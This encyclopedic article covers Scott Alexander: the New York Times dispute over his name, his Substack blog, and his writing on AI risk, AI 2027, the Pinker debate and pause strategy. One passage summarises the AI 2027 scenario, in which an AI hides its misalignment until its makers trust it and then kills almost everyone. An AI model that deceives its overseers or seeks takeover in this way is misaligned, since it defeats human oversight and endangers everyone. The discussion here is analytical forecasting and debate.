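Metz added that he had found the name in less than five minutes. But Alexander was worried about patients who searched for his name and found the blog. A commenter on the interview pointed out that finding the blog from the name was harder, and that an article in the Times would have made it easy. Metz's point about influence is a good reason for writing about Alexander, but it doesn't explain what readers would have learned from his surname. Jackson could not see why the name was essential either, though he warned that the public had only Alexander's word for what had happened.

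Nobody had a strong legal case against the Times. In *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, a contributor to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog written mostly by law professors, noted that the United States has no general law against doxing and that the word has no clear definition.

The charge of inconsistency is harder to dismiss. The Free Beacon found that the Times had called a co-host of the left-wing podcast Chapo Trap House by his pseudonym, Virgil Texas, in a profile that February. It had also quoted a baseball analyst under the pseudonym Tom Tango, and in 2015 it had granted anonymity to a source "because she has always wanted to be an anonymous source". A Slate Star Codex contributor known as "bean" wrote that Metz had readily agreed to use his pseudonym in the story about the blog. Most of these people were sources, and the paper's published rules on anonymity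 are mainly about sources. Virgil Texas is the closest comparison because the profile was about his own podcast, and his case suggests that editors had more discretion than Metz told Alexander. Alexander's best guess was that some rule existed and that his story had gone to an editor who applied it strictly.

He also apologised to the paper for giving it no more than a day's warning that he would delete the blog, which he admitted must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum, and for asking readers to email a technology editor. He had assumed that assistants sorted her mail, but hundreds or thousands of messages went to her own work inbox.

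### "Silicon Valley's Safe Space"

The name was already public when Metz's article came out, and people argued mostly about whether the article was fair. Metz called the blog the "epicenter" of the Rationalists and reported that powerful people in technology read it. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, praised the blog as essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Much of the article concerned the blog's openness to far-right ideas, including neoreaction, a movement Alexander had criticised at length in 2013. Metz noted that Alexander had once recommended the blog of the neoreactionary writer Nick Land. Aaronson replied that Land was then known mainly for writing about AI and philosophy.

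The most disputed passage is about Charles Murray, a co-author of *The Bell Curve*. Metz wrote that Alexander had "aligned himself with Charles Murray" in one post, and described Murray as a writer who had linked race to IQ. In the next sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had elsewhere pointed out Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

The post cited in Metz's first sentence is about poverty. In it, Alexander sorted views on the subject into quadrants and called Murray "the only public figure I can think of in the southeast quadrant with me". He added, "Neither he nor I would dare reduce all class differences to heredity." Both men doubted that a 55-year-old Kentucky trucker could learn to code, and both favoured a guaranteed basic income. Aaronson called their position "hereditarian leftism". Alexander's paragraph doesn't mention race. Metz's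 two sentences are each defensible, but together they suggest an agreement that the post does not contain. In his published reply, Alexander called the view he shared with Murray "unrelated" to the offensive ones. That goes a little too far, because his paragraph implies that heredity explains some of the difference between classes.

Alexander's reply also addressed three other claims, including Metz's statement that he portrayed some feminists as "something close to Voldemort", the villain of the Harry Potter books. Alexander said the comparison, from 2014, was about a specific group whom he accused of bullying people until they were traumatised and suicidal. By 2017 he had crossed the sentence out and added a plea not to quote it out of context.

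The second claim was that he had been a bad ally to women in technology. Alexander answered that there is no average difference in ability between the sexes and that women mostly lose interest in the field by high school. He said high school computer science classes are already about 80% male, much like the big technology companies. Those figures suggest that much of the gap opens before anyone applies for a job, but they can't show how the companies treat the women who do apply.

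The last claim linked him to right-wing figures such as the investor Peter Thiel. Alexander said he had met Thiel once, at a party, and exchanged about two sentences with him. He described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden. His reply answers any suggestion of friendship or political loyalty, but Metz was also writing about who read the blog, and Alexander did not dispute that it had influential readers.

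Aaronson had spent many hours helping Metz with the story, and his criticism is the most detailed. He found no false statements in the article but complained that Metz "constantly insinuates nefarious beliefs and motives" through his word choices and omissions. For example, Metz had told Aaronson in June that the community's early warnings about covid were part of the reason for the story, but the article did not mention them. Metz also left out that Alexander had talked some of his readers out of voting for Trump.

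Other writers doubted that the blog had much political effect. Noah Smith, in Noahpinion's *Silicon Valley isn’t full of fascists*, pointed out that technology companies had backed the Black Lives Matter protests and banned Donald Trump from their platforms after the attack on the Capitol. He argued that if Slate Star Codex had spent years quietly promoting right-wing ideas to the industry, it had not worked. This is reasonable evidence about the industry as a whole in early 2021, but weaker evidence about the few investors and founders Metz had in mind. Robby Soave, in Reason's *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*, thought the Times headline gave the false impression that Alexander spent his time flattering venture capitalists.

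Boing Boing's *Silicon Valley investor called for far right mob to harass vulnerable journalists* (2021) called the connection between technology leaders and the far right a serious topic, but described the article's attempt to put Slate Star Codex at the centre of it as "wild and tenuous". The journalist Eric Newcomer was less critical of Metz. In *Weekend reading*, he agreed with much of what Smith and other critics had written, but thought it conflicted with the article less than they supposed.

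In January, Alexander wrote that the Times bore him no ill will and had done the right thing by dropping the story. In February, he wrote that the paper's article had misrepresented him in retaliation for his public objection to its policy. He offered little evidence, only the article's tone and earlier warnings from unnamed people "in the know". Matthew Yglesias, writing on Slow Boring, called the article "terrible" but thought Alexander's view of it was too conspiratorial.

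In *My New Band Is*, Spiers defended the Times and ridiculed the idea of a vendetta. She wrote that most people at the paper had never heard of the blog and "they are not thinking about Scott or the site at all". Greer, who had helped with the petition, agreed with her about this but little else. In *The Framers and the Framed*, published on The Scholar's Stage, he argued that the paper had been wrong to threaten to name Alexander and had then misrepresented him, but without malice. In his view, a reporter short of time had fitted an unfamiliar community into a story his editors already wanted to tell. Greer's evidence about those editors comes from one former employee, who recalled reporters looking for material to match a "narrative" agreed in advance. Even so, his explanation assumes less than Alexander's because it doesn't involve a plot.

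Metz stood by the article in 2024. He told Davis of the Murray passage, "It's also true that what I wrote was true," and added that readers could interpret it in different ways. He said that Alexander and the community often discussed race and intelligence, that there was a lot of "dancing around those areas", and that much of the reporting behind the story had not made it into print. Without that reporting, readers can judge the implication only by the Murray post, which doesn't support it.

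Davis also asked about Kelsey Piper, a journalist close to the community. Metz had written that she thought "discussing both critics and supporters could be unfair" and wanted him to prove statistically which side was right. Piper told Davis that she had criticised the habit of only quoting one person from each side. When Metz asked whether the blog led people towards right-wing extremism, she had suggested checking its reader surveys and the traffic to right-wing sites. Metz said that he had gone over everything with her before publication and that she objected only afterwards.

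### Substack and the new blog

By September 2020, Substack, a newsletter host that takes a share of what subscribers pay, had made Alexander what he called an "extremely generous" offer. A confidentiality agreement kept him from giving the amount. The offer also appealed to him because he thought he would be safer on a platform that promised to defend its writers, and because Substack agreed to build a comment section like his old blog's and to let him turn off its reminders to subscribe.

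In September he expected to paywall only some open threads, where readers talk about whatever they like. By the launch he said he might also restrict "a few very impulsive Culture War posts" to stop them from going viral. Everything else stayed free. A subscription cost $10 a month or $100 a year, with a discount for people who could not afford the full price.

Readers commenting on Astral Codex Ten welcomed Alexander back, but many thought the price was high. One said that single-author newsletters usually cost $5. Another pointed to Yglesias, who had accepted $250,000 from Substack for his first year in exchange for a much larger share of his revenue than usual, and stood to lose heavily by the deal. A third wondered whether subscribing straight away would help Alexander or mostly help Substack. Some readers reported seeing links to subscriber-only posts, which Substack had promised to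 hide from non-subscribers. Alexander told those who feared that Substack might one day restrict his writing that "if I start feeling too constrained, I'll leave". He wrote in his reply to Metz's article, less than a month after the launch, that he had "made a lot of money".

Alexander continued several features of the old blog on the new one. Before the deletion, he had promised a book review contest, and readers had already sent in entries. It became a regular event in which readers write long reviews and vote for the best. He also continued the reader survey. According to Greer, about 7,000 people answered more than seventy questions, and Alexander used the results for his own research, such as whether birth order effects are biological or social. In one survey before the move, 13% of respondents called themselves effective altruists. The share among all readers may be lower, since people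 who choose to answer that many questions are probably keener than the average reader.

Alexander had long graded his own predictions in public, and on Astral Codex Ten he added a contest in which readers predict the same events. He also funds applicants' projects through ACX Grants, which began in 2021.

In "Child's Play", an article in the March 2026 issue of Harper's Magazine, Sam Kriss called Alexander "a titanic figure" among rationalists and reported that his readers hold regular meetups in about two hundred cities. According to Kriss, Alexander's admirers include some extremely powerful people in Silicon Valley, and many of them consider him the most significant intellectual of the age. Kriss was exaggerating for comic effect, and he was describing Alexander's fans, not the general public. He found Alexander "almost comically gentle" in person.

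## Writing and forecasting on artificial intelligence

Alexander read Yudkowsky's warnings about AI on LessWrong before he started Slate Star Codex. His best-known essay on the subject, "Meditations on Moloch", published on 30 July 2014, is mostly about competitions that leave everyone worse off but that nobody can safely quit. The title comes from Allen Ginsberg's poem "Howl", in which Moloch, an ancient god associated with child sacrifice, stands for the cruelty of modern civilisation. Alexander used the name for competition that forces people to sacrifice what they value.

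### The trap in "Meditations on Moloch"

One of his examples is a lake with a thousand fish farms, each with a different owner and making $1,000 a month. Waste from each farm lowers every farm's income by $1, so together they make no profit. Then somebody invents a filter that costs $300 a month to run. Every farm installs one, and each makes $700.

An owner called Steve switches off his filter. He saves $300 and loses only $1 to his own pollution, so he makes $999 while the others make $699. They start to copy him. By the time 400 filters are off, Steve makes $600, less than when everyone filtered, and the farms that still filter make $300. Switching his own filter back on would cost him another $299. Instead he persuades every other owner except Mike to sign a pact to run their filters, and Mike now makes $999. The others notice and start to copy Mike, as they copied Steve. All the owners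 would rather have a thousand filters running than none, but each of them always earns more by polluting.

Alexander concluded from cases like this that when people compete hard for one thing, anyone who gives up something else of value to get more of it pulls ahead. The rest have to do the same or drop out, and those who remain end up in the same relative positions as before, without the thing they gave up. Spare resources, physical limits and the need to please customers or voters slow this process, but Alexander expected technology to weaken all of them. The remaining check was coordination, which works only if the people who want it are strong enough to enforce it.

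Superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human, could complete the trap or end it. Alexander borrowed from the philosopher Nick Bostrom to describe a future economy in which competition has removed everything unproductive, perhaps including consciousness. Bostrom had compared it to a Disneyland with no children. But a superintelligence that shared human values and had no serious rival could enforce the pact that the fish farmers couldn't. Alexander called such a ruler a gardener and hoped people would build one.

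The remedy is much more doubtful than the diagnosis. It requires a single unchallenged power, whose builders would have to get its values right while racing other builders to finish first. This competition has much the same structure as the lake example. Alexander's later arguments about AI largely concern how people should behave in that race.

### His estimates of the risk

In March 2023, Alexander put the chance of AI killing everyone at about 33% in *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, and admitted that he went back and forth more than he could justify. Yudkowsky's estimate was above 90%. Alexander was more hopeful about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the aims their makers intend. He thought AIs clever enough to help with alignment research might well arrive before AIs clever enough to kill everyone.

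He later gave a figure of about one in five in *My AI Opinions*, according to Pinker's *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026). Pinker combines this with the earlier estimate of 33% into a range, although the two come from separate posts. Both are personal judgements, not the output of a model. Alexander has called his own number unstable, so the change from 33% to 20% is not very informative.

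### AI 2027

Alexander's fame made his part in AI 2027 look larger than it was. The scenario was mainly the work of a team led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project. In 2021 Kokotajlo had published a forecast of the next five years of AI. Alexander thought it read like a slightly garbled history of what then happened, despite some errors. For example, Kokotajlo had expected US limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022, and the rise in AI propaganda he predicted did not happen.

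In *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander wrote that he had volunteered part-time on the scenario since October 2024, doing "some writing and publicity work". He is listed as an author, but he took no credit for the forecast or for most of the writing and publicity. He joined Kokotajlo on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast to promote the scenario, and compared himself to a Hollywood actor looking concerned while an aid expert explains a famine.

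He also wrote or co-wrote posts for the project's blog and told Astral Codex Ten readers that most of his AI blogging would move there for a while. One post, "Beyond The Last Horizon", was about a finding by the evaluation group METR that the length of tasks AI models could complete was doubling every seven months. Alexander and the team predicted faster growth, and the next models OpenAI released, a few days later, fitted their curve.

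In the scenario, AI agents improve gradually through 2025 and 2026. In 2027 they become good enough at coding to speed up AI research itself, pass human level around the middle of the year and reach superintelligence by early 2028. The US government draws AI companies into a relationship like the one it has with defence contractors. China steals the leading American model and nearly keeps pace, and both countries cut corners on safety. Machines run most of the economy by about 2029. In the "race" ending, the AI waits until its makers believe they have solved alignment, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. If alignment succeeds, power by default goes to a few dozen technology magnates and government officials, a result Alexander thought it fair to call "technofeudalism".

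*AI 2027* is named for its authors' mode, the single year they thought AI research was most likely to take off. Their medians, the dates by which they thought the chance reached 50%, were later. Kokotajlo's moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and other members, including Alexander, had medians in the later 2020s or early 2030s. The median can fall after the mode because the later years can add up to more than half the probability even if none is as likely as 2027. Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

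In December 2025 he wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 412* that he was not an employee of the AI Futures Project, did not represent it and "just" rewrote some of its drafts. He thought the podcast had made him seem more central than he was, so he would stop writing for the project's blog, though he might still do occasional unpaid work. He still agreed with the forecasts, apart from slight disagreements and caveats. He was distancing himself for public relations reasons, because the team was careful about its image and he was "more of a loose cannon". His name is not on any post listed on the project's blog from 31 December 2025 to 2 October 2026.

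The AI Futures Project kept revising its forecasts after the scenario came out. It published an improved model of AI timelines on 31 December 2025, graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in February 2026, and updated its timelines again in April and August.

### The exchange with Steven Pinker

Pinker, who had signed the 2020 petition asking the New York Times not to name Alexander, has long been sceptical about AI catastrophe. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018) he argued that intelligence does not bring a desire for power, and that people brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI would hardly be foolish enough to give it control without testing it. In September 2026 some of his social media posts annoyed Alexander, who challenged him on X to a public debate with money at stake.

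Pinker declined on 26 September in an open letter in the magazine Quillette. He wrote that live debates were a poor way to find the truth, denied making personal attacks, and offered four arguments for Alexander to answer. The first was that people who predict doom treat intelligence as a single quantity that can grow without limit. Pinker thought any intelligent system would be good at some problems and bad at others, and that it could learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

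Alexander replied on 6 October with *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026). He agreed that debates were a bad way to find the truth but said that had not been his purpose. He thought Pinker's public writing on AI was "dishonorable" and joked that he had proposed a debate only because California law forbade a duel.

He answered the first argument by saying that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that at some point they will pass humans. He accepted that progress would level off eventually, but saw no reason to expect this at or just below the human level. He also disputed the claim that intelligence is not one thing, arguing that abilities tend to go together in humans, other primates and rats, and that the AI models that translate best also tend to write the best sonnets and forecast politics best.

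Much of the letter's force comes from Pinker's past predictions. In a 2022 debate, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus pointed out that GPT-3 could not count the trophies on a table after someone added one to the two already there. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures, and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't. GPT-4 could do the sum. In 2023 Pinker doubted that AI would improve exponentially. By the time of the letter, an internal OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

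This record is strong evidence against expecting progress to stop soon, but weaker evidence against Pinker's point about observation, because mathematical proofs need no experiments. If new drugs, weapons or factories require slow physical tests, superintelligence might take longer to transform the world than AI 2027 suggests, though the delay would not make superintelligence safe.

Pinker returned to the subject on 23 November in a long Quillette essay that distinguished AI safety from AI doom. He began with the extermination scene from the race ending and noted that 2027 was about six weeks away. He acknowledged that 2027 was only the authors' modal year and that their medians were later. A reader could still easily take 2027 as the date of the extermination, which the scenario puts in 2030.

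His 2018 argument about testing is a stronger challenge to Alexander, because the race ending requires people to hand enormous power to a system they could have examined first. AI 2027 gives two reasons why they might. The AI appears to pass the tests, and the US and China each fear pausing while the other continues. The second reason is another example of the fish-farm trap, and how convincing it is depends on whether governments and companies can agree to stop.

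### "Against SURA"

Without such an agreement, a company that takes the danger seriously has to decide whether to stop alone. In *Against SURA*, posted on LessWrong on 31 October 2026, Alexander opposed a position he called SURA, short for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". As he described it, companies that take alignment seriously should stop even if they expect others to race on, and their employees should quit, including those who work on alignment. The position also holds that countries should ban or heavily restrict AI progress without waiting for rivals such as China.

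He compared SURA with two broader plans, adapting labels from the AI Futures Project. His Plan A is a global pause on AI development, ideally for decades. People could use the pause to research alignment or ways to increase human intelligence, or try to make it permanent. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* has a narrower Plan A, in which humanity delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders.

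Plan C is Alexander's fallback if no global pause happens. The leading companies that take alignment seriously would agree to pause for as long as their lead over the nearest company that doesn't. With a six-month lead, they would spend six months using AIs on the brink of superintelligence to research alignment. They would then release a "hopefully-aligned superintelligence" just before the rival caught up. Alexander called this dangerous but found it hard to think of anything better without a global pause.

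Alexander wanted people to work as hard as they could for Plan A while preparing for Plan C. He complained that some were giving up their chances of carrying out Plan C for little or no improvement in the odds of Plan A. He argued that if only the careful companies stopped, the careless ones would build superintelligence first.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied on 2 November in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He accepted that Plan A probably won't happen and that many of the futures in which humanity survives depend on Plan C, and he called this Alexander's strongest point. But he thought the world as a whole could prepare for both plans without every person or group having to do so. He wrote that extreme forms of SURA might damage Plan C, while reasonable ones would probably help it. He also argued that anyone building something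 that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop.

The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving thought Alexander had attacked a weak version of the unilateral pause. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, Irving (2026) proposed that one company stop its frontier training runs, move staff to alignment and products, and resume training if nobody followed. This would keep most of what Plan C needs. Irving also disputed that companies would find it easier to promise to pause if others did, because they would then have to act on ambiguous evidence about their rivals' actions. Alexander's case is strongest against a company that stops for good. The fish-farm example is also a poor guide, because one filter among a thousand hardly matters, while a pause by one of the few leading AI companies could change what the others do.

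Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, had counted Alexander among his top five heroes since his teens. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (28 November 2026), Buterin argued that Plan C contradicted the ethics of Alexander's older essays. In "Guided by the Beauty of Our Weapons", Alexander had preferred methods such as logical argument, which favour whoever is right, to methods such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Buterin thought a race to build superintelligence before the bad guys was a method of the second kind, since every side believes it is the good one.

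In Buterin's version of Plan C, the careful companies start by racing today to widen their lead as much as possible. Alexander's version starts after efforts to get a global pause have failed, and its central step is a pause among companies. Buterin's reading has some basis, because Alexander wrote that Plan C benefits from having the careful companies "as far in the lead as possible". They disagree partly about whether the careful companies should speed up now to gain that lead.

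Alexander answered on X, in a reply that *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race* (Pace, 2026) quotes at length. He repeated that he wanted a mutual pause that included governments, or failing that, a pause among the careful companies. He accepted that the companies might not manage this, but denied that the better side should then surrender. He wrote that he supports the Democrats as the lesser of two evils and would not ask them to drop out of a race if that let Republicans win. He also would not ask Ukraine to surrender because war is evil, or ask one country to give up its nuclear weapons while its enemies kept theirs.

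Ben Pace, who helped organise the 2020 petition for Alexander, thought these comparisons left out the harm done by the better side's own project. In one of his alternatives, drug cartels are arming to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens arms to overthrow it first, promising to restore democracy. Pace asked whether the government should reward the citizens or arrest them too. His objection is strongest against the nuclear comparison, because a country can keep nuclear weapons for decades without firing them, while Plan C ends with the release of a superintelligence. Whether Plan C is better than stopping depends on how much safer a few months of alignment research would make the superintelligence, and how much the careful companies speed up the race by taking part.

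### AI forecasters

In *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (19 November 2026), Alexander reported that specialised AI systems equalled or beat the best human forecasters on traditional questions, such as whether a party will win an election. General models like ChatGPT and Claude were about six months behind. Until recently, he wrote, anyone who wanted forecasts that good on their own question had to hire a team of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of prediction, which cost thousands of dollars and took several weeks.

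Alexander thought AI was still unproven on three harder kinds of question. One was conditional forecasting, which means predicting what will happen if something else does, such as how a Democratic victory would change the chance of a stock market crash. About a year earlier, the Forecasting Research Institute had found that AI systems were significantly worse at this. The experts he spoke to expected gradual improvement and thought the systems were still behind top superforecasters.

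Causal forecasts are harder still. A bad economy might help the Democrats win and then continue after the election, so a correct conditional forecast could link their victory to a bad economy they had not caused. An AI could try to separate cause from correlation by forecasting many combinations of circumstances and comparing cases that differ only in who wins. Ten yes-or-no variables give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a human team. The method fails if it leaves out an important variable. The institute is testing it in the strategy game Freeciv, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens. Alexander thought this could provide preliminary evidence, though the real world is harder to predict.

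The last kind is forecasts of AI progress. Alexander thought these could be useful quickly, because rationalists and effective altruists already take forecasts seriously and are heavily involved in AI safety. But he wrote that the best human and AI forecasters had underestimated progress every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous mathematical questions that includes Navier–Stokes. One miss proves little, since events with a 5% chance should happen one time in twenty. Repeated misses in the same direction are better evidence of a bias. Some of the experts, however, did not think there was a problem.
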